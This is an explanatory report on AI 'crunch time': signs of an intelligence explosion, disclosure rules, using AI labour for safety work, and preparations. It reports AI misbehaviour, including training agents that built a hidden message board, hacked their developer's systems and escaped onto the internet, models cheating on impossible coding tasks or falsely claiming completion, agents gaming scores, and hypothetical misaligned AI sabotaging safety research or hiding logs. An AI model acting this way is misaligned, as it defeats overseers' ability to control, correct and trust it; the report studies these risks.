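Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. This is too late if the danger comes from a model used only internally, because a system that is very good at AI R&D could help build several successors before the public hears of it. Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Reports at release might be enough if companies also guaranteed that their internal models were never far ahead of their public ones.

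She would also like them to report how they use AI internally, how much faster their staff think it makes them, and the results of any trials. She wants them to report the worst incidents too, such as a model that lied about something important and covered up the logs.

Companies have reasons not to disclose how fast they are making discoveries. If a company reveals that it is unusually fast, competitors will try to copy it, and if it reveals that it is slow, investors may lose confidence. A third party could collect the figures and publish an anonymous total for the industry, but there are so few leading companies that people could probably still guess each company's figures.

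Wiblin suggested giving the information to a government agency that could keep it secret. He once worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, which can demand almost any document from any company in the country. Cotra thinks telling a government is better than telling nobody, but she doubts it would be enough. Nobody yet knows exactly which indicators matter, so the evidence needs open scientific debate. An agency with ten or even fifty people assigned to the task would struggle to interpret the data quickly and confidently enough to raise the alarm.

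Even if the agency judged correctly, other people would have to accept its judgment. Cotra compares this to the weeks of public discussion after Joe Biden's 2024 debate performance, which ended with him leaving the presidential race. A small group with official authority could hardly have produced the same result. She imagines a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, looking at the data and announcing that he has changed his mind. That is about as close to a fire alarm as anyone has proposed, but it requires that he have access to the data.

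Leaks are a poor substitute for official, undisputed figures. Cotra says AI safety people in the San Francisco area have benefited from knowing people at the companies, but rumours heard at parties don't influence policy in Washington, London or Brussels the way official figures can.

Two state laws require large developers to disclose some of the relevant information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, and a report each time they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report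 serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

California's summaries cover internal models on roughly the schedule Cotra wants, but they go to an agency and are exempt from public records requests. Neither law requires a company to disclose how much AI is speeding up its research. Cotra doesn't think her whole wish list is worth a major political fight. She would identify the few items that would best show whether an intelligence explosion was happening and push for those.

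### What the 2026 measurements found

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing some of this voluntarily. Its headline figure was that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale behind the figure. The research group Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3 it does large chunks of the work under close direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at level 3 or above.

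None of the work was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to update it regularly.

The index is limited partly by its method, which relied on Claude to assess how much work Claude was doing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. These judgments could easily be right, but it would help to have people check a sample of them.

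The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose all tasks used to take equally long, and the 26% led by Claude now take no time. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise Claude's tasks, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks.

Two other readings from September were more reassuring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration sustains itself only if each round of improvements adds at least as much speed as the one before. If a 10% speed-up leads to improvements that add another 5%, those add another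 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20%. A company could therefore double its speed without being in an intelligence explosion, though the feedback might get stronger later.

The newest estimate comes from the METR assessment that the November forecasts drew on. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is based on unreleased models, the most recent of which finished training in September or October.

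This fits with the system card better than it seems. If AI caused two-thirds of the extra speed, it would account for a 1.6-fold acceleration by itself, which is short of double. An alarm set to go off at a twofold acceleration caused by AI might well not have gone off, even though the acceleration was large enough for forecasters to bring their dates forward.

METR's main estimate depends on benchmark scores, the weakest evidence on Cotra's list, although the index it uses combines many benchmarks and so saturates more slowly than a single one. The results of staff surveys were much more dramatic. People using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They may be exaggerating, as METR's earlier work suggests, or they may be right about their own tasks while the company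 still has to wait for experiments to run and for people to decide what to try next. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He admitted that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was causing the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

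That is a fair reason to hide methods but a weaker one to hide measurements, since a rival learns little from knowing only that Anthropic's research has sped up. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Until other companies allow similar investigations, nobody outside them can tell whether Anthropic is typical.

### Three announcements

People were saying that crunch time had arrived, or was close, well before these measurements, and whether they were right depends on which definition of crunch time their claims relied on.

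*The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, January 2025) argued that there was "a good chance we're entering crunch time". Its reasons included shorter timelines, Trump's return to office, OpenAI's o1 model (which gave better answers when it ran for longer) and the low cost of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. The post concluded that many plans for AI governance were obsolete and that work that would have an effect within a few years had become much more important.

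This claim can be true only on the calendar or change-of-mode definition. It was plainly false on Cotra's definition, since Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D even a year later. On the calendar definition, it could still turn out to be right if the point of no return comes before about 2029. The post's recommendations didn't require crunch time to have started, because they rested on the argument that a 30% chance of timelines under four years could be enough to make such timelines a top priority.

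For Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, crunch time begins once AI can greatly speed up AI R&D. In April 2026 he said it was "arguably here now". He cited predictions Cotra made in January, which had started to come true within a couple of months, and Anthropic's new Mythos model, which had reportedly found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

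That is Cotra's capability definition with a lower threshold, because AI can accelerate research a lot without fully automating it. METR's later estimate partly supports Labenz, since by then progress at Anthropic had been unusually fast for months. But his own evidence was mostly indirect. Finding security flaws shows that a model is very good at one kind of technical work, and forecasts that come true early show that progress is fast, but neither shows that AI is causing the progress.

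In August 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, published *Into the endgame*. The post says that humanity has entered a new stage, that the point of no return is approaching, and that the next generation of AI will probably bring loss of control or a large-scale catastrophe. This is crunch time in the calendar sense, though the post doesn't use the phrase. PauseAI also demands a change of mode, telling laboratory staff to quit and blow the whistle, and funders to move their money from alignment research to policy and advocacy.

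PauseAI's evidence is a series of incidents at OpenAI over the summer. By its account, agents in training built a hidden message board, hacked OpenAI's own systems and got onto the internet in late May. OpenAI noticed in early July, when a system crashed. It fixed the flaws that the agents had used and resumed training two days later, but by 16 July the agents had broken out again and attacked Hugging Face. This is good evidence that a leading company couldn't contain its own systems and was slow to notice. It is weak evidence about how soon people will lose the ability to respond, and OpenAI did later pause some of its training.

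Cotra's stricter test for crunch time is full or almost full automation of AI R&D, and the published figures don't show that this had happened by November 2026. In August, AI did only about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and it did that work under supervision. Crunch time had probably started by her looser description, in which AI is just starting to automate a lot of the work. Anyone who declares crunch time should say which definition they are using.

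### When to act on a sign

No sign settles the question, so people have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the window has already opened, and that a sign such as a jump in a company's reported research speed appears in 80% of the cases where it has opened and 20% of the cases where it hasn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, the window has opened in 100, and 80 of those show the sign. It hasn't opened in the other 900, but 180 of those show the sign too. Seeing the sign therefore raises the chance that the window has opened from 10% to 80 in 260, or about 31%.

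A second, independent sign of the same quality would appear in 64 of the 80 true cases and 36 of the 180 false ones, raising the probability from 31% to 64%. If the second sign is only another article about the first, the probability stays at 31%. If it draws on much of the same evidence, and so appears in 90% of those true cases and 60% of those false ones, the probability rises only to 40%. Most of the November evidence came from inside one company, so counting each piece as a separate sign could overstate the probability.

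Whether 31% is enough depends on how much work a mistake would waste. Suppose the window lasts twelve months, so someone who never responds loses twelve months of useful work, and the second sign, if it comes, takes three months to appear. The table shows the average loss, in months of work, for someone who has just seen the first sign.

| Cost of responding to a false alarm | Act on the first sign | Wait for the second sign | Ignore both signs |
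|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 12 months | 8.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 24 months | 16.6 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

A researcher who can drop a side project and pick it up again a month later should act on the first sign. Someone who would have to leave a job that takes a year to replace should wait for the second. An organisation that would have to close a training programme and spend two years rebuilding it shouldn't act on either.

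The last result changes if work in the window is especially valuable. If each window month is worth three ordinary months, the loss from a false alarm is only a third as large when measured in window months. Waiting for the second sign then becomes the best choice in the bottom row as well, with an average loss of 2.6 window months. The same applies to anyone whose hesitation would lose more than their own year of work, such as an official whose approval others need before they can act.

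The table leaves out the effect of repeated alarms. Acting on every first sign means being wrong 69% of the time, and people who have followed two false alarms may not follow the third. People still heed fire alarms despite so many false ones partly because leaving a building takes only a few minutes. The reader of Tyre's post who asked about different levels of alert may have had the right idea. After a first sign, people could take steps that are easy to reverse, such as clearing their calendars and checking the evidence with people inside the companies. They could wait for stronger evidence before resigning or making large grants, which are hard to take back.

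## Using AI labour for safety inside the window

Twelve months is very little time to solve alignment and get society ready for superintelligence. People who think it might be enough mostly expect AI to do the work. They expect that once AI systems are good at AI research, companies will move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from later systems.

Speaking to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, Cotra said the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included some version of this. She said all three companies expected AI to do more and more of the safety work, though some were more explicit about a specific crunch time. According to Wiblin's summary of the conversation, none of them had committed to redirecting any particular share of its AI labour.

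### One generation at a time

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the alignment part of the plan in some detail, mainly to criticise it. In their version, developers first build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The agents then work with human researchers to align the next generation and estimate how likely it is not to be scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which help to assess the generation after that. Humans delegate more of the research each time, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents are better than people at all of it.

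The hope is that each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, so nobody has to align a superintelligence from scratch. But mistakes can accumulate. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of going right, the whole chain has only a 77% chance. To get 95% for the whole chain, each step would have to be about 99% reliable. If the first agents are already scheming, there is little reason to trust what they say about their successors.

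Other AI systems would work on protecting society more directly. Those good at finding security flaws in power grids and weapons systems could patch the flaws before attackers used them. Others could help detect new pathogens and develop treatments, and robots might speed up the manufacture of protective equipment. Cotra also wants AI to help people reason and negotiate, for example by finding policies that large numbers of people would like. She includes several stranger problems in this category, such as how to divide up resources in space without a race to grab them.

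These jobs need different skills, and AI that is good at AI research may be bad at some of them. This is partly why Cotra expects AI labour to be most useful inside the window. By then, AI systems could do the research needed to make AI good at biological defence or moral philosophy. She doesn't think anyone should wait until then to use AI where it already helps.

Cotra admits that it sounds crazy to expect AI to solve a problem that AI is causing, but she argues that people have often used general-purpose technologies this way. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police have cars too, and people use computers to defend against hacking as well as to hack. She still considers AI a harder case, because people might have only a year to get it right.

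### What has to go right

The strategy requires the window to last at least six months or so, and people have to notice it coming. Even twelve months may be too short for an unprepared organisation. A company would use half of that time if it spent three months arguing about whether to redirect its AI labour and three more setting up projects. Cotra thinks large companies find it very hard to change anything suddenly. She would like them to increase safety's share of AI labour steadily as the systems improve, so that the final increase is small.

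AI also has to become useful for safety before it becomes uncontrollable. This is why Cotra worries about systems that are good only at AI research tasks, such as making future models learn from less data. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system isn't very troubling in itself, since it couldn't take over or invent other technologies. Cotra replied that it might find a training method that quickly produced a general superintelligence.

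A milder imbalance seems more likely, since companies work hardest on making AI good at coding and AI research. Training a system to write a convincing proposal is easier than training it to run a team for a year, so an AI might design an excellent device against engineered diseases but be no help in manufacturing ten billion of those devices. A specialised model might also learn to design viruses before any model understood medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures. More encouragingly, much safety research looks a lot like ordinary machine-learning research, and Cotra says her friends who do this kind of work already get large speed-ups from AI.

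The systems might also have reasons to do the work badly. Wiblin suggested that alignment was the worst job to give an AI that might be misaligned, because it could sabotage the research meant to correct it. Cotra thought other kinds of work carried the same risk. An AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do poor work on biological defence. A misaligned AI would also have a reason not to help people think more clearly, since they might then realise it was misaligned.

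At the start, people probably won't know whether they can trust the AI systems. Checking everything slows the work down, but checking too little may give AI the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic about getting useful work out of early systems that aren't vastly smarter than people. If that fails, she hopes transparency rules would make the failure widely known and lead to a slowdown. But people would then have to do the safety work without AI's help.

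### A hundred workers out of 100,000

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail simply because companies won't redirect much labour to safety. Competitors will be putting them under tremendous pressure just when the plan requires them to hold back. She imagines a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very smart people, of whom perhaps 100, or 0.1%, work on safety. Those 100 might still outnumber the company's previous human safety staff, so the company could truthfully say that it had expanded its safety work. A 50% share would be 50,000 workers, 500 times as many.

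Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers only one week, and compute isn't the same as labour, because a single large experiment can use a lot of compute. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which says the company would expect its numbers to shift if laboratories coordinated on slowing down.

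The share of AI labour that safety needs depends on how hard safety research is compared with capability research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building the next generation takes 50,000 worker-years of capability research and making it safe takes 10,000 worker-years of safety research. The table shows what happens if the company divides 100,000 AI workers between the two.

| Share on safety | Workers on safety | Time until the next generation | Safety work done by then, in worker-years |
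|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 6.0 months | 50 |
| 6% | 6,000 | 6.4 months | 3,200 |
| 16.7% | 16,667 | 7.2 months | 10,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 12 months | 50,000 |

In this example, the company needs to put a sixth of its workers on safety, however many workers it has. With a million workers and the same shares, the safety team would be ten times as large, but the next generation would arrive in a tenth of the time, so the team would get the same amount done before then. A large absolute increase in safety work therefore helps little if capability research grows just as fast.

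The table also shows how much redirection slows a company that does it alone. With a sixth of its workers on safety, it takes 1.2 months longer to build the next generation than it would with almost none. If the leading companies are within a month of each other, as Cotra expects, that delay would be enough to lose the lead. Among other simplifications, the example ignores that some experiments take the same time however many workers there are, and that the ten-thousandth researcher on a problem probably adds less than the tenth. Both could apply to capability research as well, so it isn't obvious whether they raise or lower the share that safety needs.

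The extra labour could also come from computing power that would otherwise serve customers, rather than from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that makes this shift, so new capabilities arrive on the same dates but with more safety work done. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and taking computing power from customers, with more of it taken early on, lowers this to 51%. In another version, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. These figures result from the model's assumptions and aren't evidence about the actual risk, but they suggest that a company afraid of falling behind has another source of computing power for safety research.

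Customers and investors might not accept a company diverting AI labour to safety. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking public offerings, although OpenAI had decided not to go public in 2026. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to keep its paying customers happy.

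### Half of what?

Wiblin suggested that companies could sign a contract to spend, say, half of their computing power on safety, so that none would lose its relative position. Cotra said such a contract would probably run into big antitrust problems. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have since raised a similar concern, warning that coordination between the laboratories could count as restricting output. Amodei wants the US government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, but Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, doesn't think the companies need one. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, worries instead that stricter safety standards could help the leading laboratories stay ahead.

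A government could require the 50% share by law, but the law would have to define safety research, and some of the work in Cotra's plan is hard to classify. Training an AI in biological defence protects people but also makes the AI more capable, and making a model more honest is alignment work that also improves the product. A company under pressure could classify a lot of product development as safety research without saying anything clearly false.

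The law would also have to specify what the 50% is a share of. If a company uses half its computing power to serve customers and half for research, 50% of its research computing is a quarter of the total. Cotra would want separate figures for the shares of human labour, internal AI labour, and fine-tuning effort. A company could do well on one of these and badly on the others.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose defining capability research instead. Companies would log each task's computing time and details such as the model involved, then classify the tasks and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, auditors could check a 50% safety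 share fairly well, but they might not be able to tell a company that used 6% for safety from one that used none.

Limiting capability research also doesn't guarantee that the rest of a company's computing power goes to safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, but serving customers takes 51%, which leaves 29% for safety and everything else. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has proposed separate minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. That would deal with this problem, but it would require defining safety research after all.

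Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. Cotra imagined auditors going around a company asking team leaders what they were working on. She thought this would take regulators with deep technical knowledge, who mostly don't exist yet. Anthropic has since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic says its evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. They could therefore expose a low safety share but would have no power to raise it.

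### What AI researchers have managed so far

Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what the redirected workers could do. Both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and making up facts. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. Each method was scored on three to five benchmarks, and the experimenters rejected any method that made the model significantly less capable.

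The agents made progress on all ten problems. For every problem, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two tests on flattery, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

The experimenters also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, allowing them up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a person cost $150. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI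 result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its advantage was probably luck.

A smaller experiment was closer to the generation-by-generation plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive given that Sonnet 5 is the weaker model, but the two were very close in ability, and the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

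Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. Most were attempts to resubmit the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the reported results came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that cheating could be harder to catch in AI researchers trained to put more weight on their scores.

The other experiment set much less well-defined tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two then-unpublished papers by human researchers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and a further budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the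 original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing the machines they ran on. The agents' first ideas resembled the original researchers', but they abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

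The AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts. This might mean that AI can judge research before it can produce it, which would help the plan a lot. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, the papers weren't borderline cases, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways when it tried one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

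The results suggest that AI labour is already useful when people can specify what success looks like, but much less useful when somebody has to decide what is worth trying. Neither experiment shows what would happen in the window. The systems hadn't automated AI research, and the failures in the first experiment were well known, whereas the ones that matter most in the window may be new. Neither experiment compared how fast the systems could improve safety with how fast they could improve capability, or tested whether a company would redirect its labour while rivals were catching up, which is Cotra's biggest worry.

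Safety research may also be slower in the window than it was in the first experiment, where each agent made about 30 attempts in two days because each test was quick. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. If each test took a week, 30 attempts in a row would take seven months. More agents could run more tests at once, but they would still have to wait for one round of results before planning the next.

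### Research that looks right

Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if the AI systems never try to sabotage it. Alignment research includes many judgements that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to get wrong. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it misbehaves. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the AI they care about.

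Human researchers make mistakes in these judgements too, but AI's mistakes may be harder to find. If people train AI by rewarding research that looks good to them, the mistakes that remain will be the ones they don't notice. AI systems may also make errors that no human would, and produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. Current models misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

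Combining many results is a further problem, even if each one is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model isn't scheming, and that each method would miss a scheming model half the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken theory and are worthless, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 10%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to make the same mistake because they share the same training. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the error, but here a company might deploy the dangerous model first.

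Perhaps the best reply is that people can choose which work to hand over. They can start with problems like those in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where humans choose the tests and AI searches for methods that pass them. If the systems aren't scheming, they have no reason to hide their mistakes until the mistakes become dangerous, so many should show up in weaker models, when the consequences are still tolerable. Small steps between generations also help, because a method that works on one model is more likely to work on the next if the two are similar.

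This reply is a good reason to use AI labour, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. At some point, a model becomes able to take over for the first time, and people have to rely on evidence from models that couldn't. Even if the last step is small, something important may change that no earlier test could have revealed. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI to make the difficult judgements well. One is to train it on similar questions that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to break each judgement into parts that are easier to check. They think both have serious unsolved problems.

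Until someone solves these problems, the amount of useful safety work may depend on how much people can check. Suppose 50,000 AI workers each produce one safety report a month, and 1,000 human experts can each properly review five a month. The experts could review only 10% of the reports. Moving the other 45,000 workers off capabilities work would still help, because it would delay the next generation of AI.

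## What to prepare before the window opens

Some kinds of work take more than twelve months even with unlimited AI labour, so people have to start them earlier. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggests choosing this work by asking what AI systems will be comparatively worst at during crunch time. By then they will understand the situation better than anyone does now, and will think and move faster. Beforehand, people can usefully contribute anything that takes a long time to set up and, in many cases, the skills that will be hardest for AI to learn.

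By the same rule, some worthwhile work should wait. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, extra money for doing it without AI makes a difference only until then.

### Work that takes years

Physical defences are the clearest example of what to prepare early. The stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that Cotra wants have to exist before any AI can design a dangerous virus.

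Ideas can take years to spread too. Cotra wants people to know about the idea of a treaty between the United States and China that slows AI down and puts a lot of computing power into solving the problems AI creates. AI systems could work out the details later, but only if somebody thinks to ask them. Cotra expects that people from both countries would still have to meet, talk and ratify a deal, however good the AI's draft was. It may therefore be fairly sensible to start planning meetings between American and Chinese diplomats now, a possibility Wiblin raised while admitting that it sounded a bit crazy.

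She also wants governments to remove the red tape that makes it harder for them than for companies to use AI. Otherwise, regulators won't be able to keep up with the companies they oversee. According to Forethought, civil servants who do sensitive work in the United States or Britain can't easily use the best publicly available models. Governments could change their rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements for future models and start training staff. A government that relies on AI advice has more to lose if the AI turns out to be misaligned, but officials who have used AI for years should at least have a better idea of when to distrust it.

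### What institutions could do early

Forethought thinks that aligning superintelligence first and leaving other problems to it is the right plan for some problems but not all, partly because human institutions won't speed up as much as technology does. If events had moved ten times as fast in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

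Some problems will arrive before AI can solve them. A leader might use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and any superintelligence built later would then work for that leader. It also takes months or years to replace a president or a chief executive, so whoever is in charge when the window opens will probably still be in charge when it closes.

Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything, and that it values a fifth of the world's resources half as much as all of them. If controlling everything is worth 100 points to it, a guaranteed fifth is worth 50, while a 20% chance of controlling everything is worth 20. Its rival, with an 80% chance, should also prefer a guaranteed 80% if it values the last fifth less than each of the others. Once one of them has won, the winner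 would only lose by sharing, so they have to make the deal beforehand. The winner might still be powerful enough to break it, and Forethought accepts that making such promises credible would be very hard.

Forethought recommends several more ordinary preparations. Governments could ensure that data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries, so that no small group controls them all. Developers could build AI tools for forecasting, checking claims and negotiating, and get people used to them before decisions become urgent. Lawyers and philosophers could start on questions that hardly anyone has studied, such as what rights digital minds should have and who may own resources in space. AI researchers could form something like a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do this soon, because they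 will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

A more controversial suggestion from Forethought is that faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for improvement later, so the intelligence explosion would start earlier but might be less sudden. This conflicts with the argument in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* that bringing the endgame forward throws away years of safety research. Faster progress now would be worthwhile only if a less sudden explosion were worth more than those years of research.

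### Getting people and teams ready

In his 2021 post on final crunch time, Tyre thought alignment researchers would need access to the most advanced systems and working relationships with developers who would use their results. This takes a while to arrange, and a researcher who first contacts a laboratory in the last six months may find that nobody has time to reply.

Tyre also expected research to shift from abstract theory to tinkering with powerful systems, and wanted people to practise tinkering beforehand. By 2026 researchers could do this every day, so it was no longer much of a preparation. His advice to learn the necessary fields early has held up better. People will still have to judge AI's work, even if AI can explain any subject on demand, and they probably can't acquire that judgement in a few weeks. Kokotajlo suggested also learning public speaking, persuasion and debate.

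Tyre suggests that a team could spend a week or a month each year trying to be as productive as possible, whatever the cost. For example, he thought he might benefit from always having somebody nearby to talk problems through with, which is too expensive in normal life but would be worth a salary in final crunch time. A practice period would show whether this helped, and might turn up cheaper habits worth keeping.

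He also wanted people to work out how much rest they need. If a researcher gets ten units of work done on a rested day and six on a tired one, five rested days a week produce 50 units, while seven tired days produce 42. The right pattern differs from person to person, and Yudkowsky once mused that his research seemed better after two days off. People who think the future depends on them will be tempted to skip rest, so it would help to have found the best pattern beforehand.

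Tyre expected new AI tools to appear once a month or faster near the end, and worried that people would use only the features that resembled their old tools. Cotra similarly thinks organisations working on safety or defences should have a team that looks out for ways to use AI as soon as it becomes useful to them.

The hardest item on Tyre's list is staying steady under pressure. He feared that people would delude themselves about the situation, become frantic or sink into depression. He wasn't sure how to prevent this, but mentioned meditation and exposure to physical danger as possibilities. Kokotajlo thought the training of military medics and officers might offer lessons, but he wondered whether armies mainly pick people who are already calm. If so, teams should decide in advance who will make the difficult calls. Another reader suspected that some groups of two to four people could get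 far more done together than separately once they trusted each other and had learned to communicate well, so it would be good to find those groups early too.

### Drills and games

Kokotajlo proposed drills in which a team spends a day or a week acting as if some event had happened. In his example, DeepMind has announced a system that passes the Turing test, meaning it can pass for a human in conversation, and will demonstrate the system in a week. Two journalists want interviews, and the AI safety community is holding an emergency meeting at five o'clock. He said that he and his colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, had discussed something similar but never got around to trying it. He also suggested "snap drills", in which people take their goals for the next two months and see how much of them they can get done in a week.

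Most of the exercises held since then have been games in which people play someone other than themselves. Facilitators of one, Intelligence Rising, ran 43 games in about four years, with players acting as governments and AI companies racing to build advanced AI. The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop games. One participant played a version in which the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. That government led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in another version, where China was the competent and worried one, and the participant thought this was because China had much less leverage.

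These results depend heavily on what the organisers believe about the world. If they think China has little leverage, a game in which China fails to stop AI isn't much evidence that it would fail in reality. Another player wished the game could have responded accurately to creative strategies, but the person running it had to make quick guesses. This player had also tried a similar game that took an hour and a half rather than more than six hours, and thought it taught them about as much.

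Games may be more useful for showing an organisation that its usual methods could fail. In September 2025, nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play a game about the arrival of AGI. In the game, wars and food shortages kept pushing their cause aside, and mass protests, one of their standard tactics, did badly because governments cracked down on them. The game doesn't show that this would happen, but a movement that relies on protests should probably have another plan. An AI safety group that relies on publishing reports or talking to officials could test itself in the same way.

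*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes an exercise that a person can do alone. The writer takes a policy proposal and tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The project thinks many proposals for dealing with AGI fail this test, and that finding where they fail can help improve them. It planned to test its own recommendations to the US government this way. The method's weakness is that writers can be too lenient with their own ideas, whereas a game has other players who are trying to win.

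The drills Kokotajlo proposed differ from these exercises because people play themselves. A team that tried one might find that nobody knew who could cancel its other projects, or that two people both expected to speak to the press. The team could also decide in advance who declares that crunch time has started.

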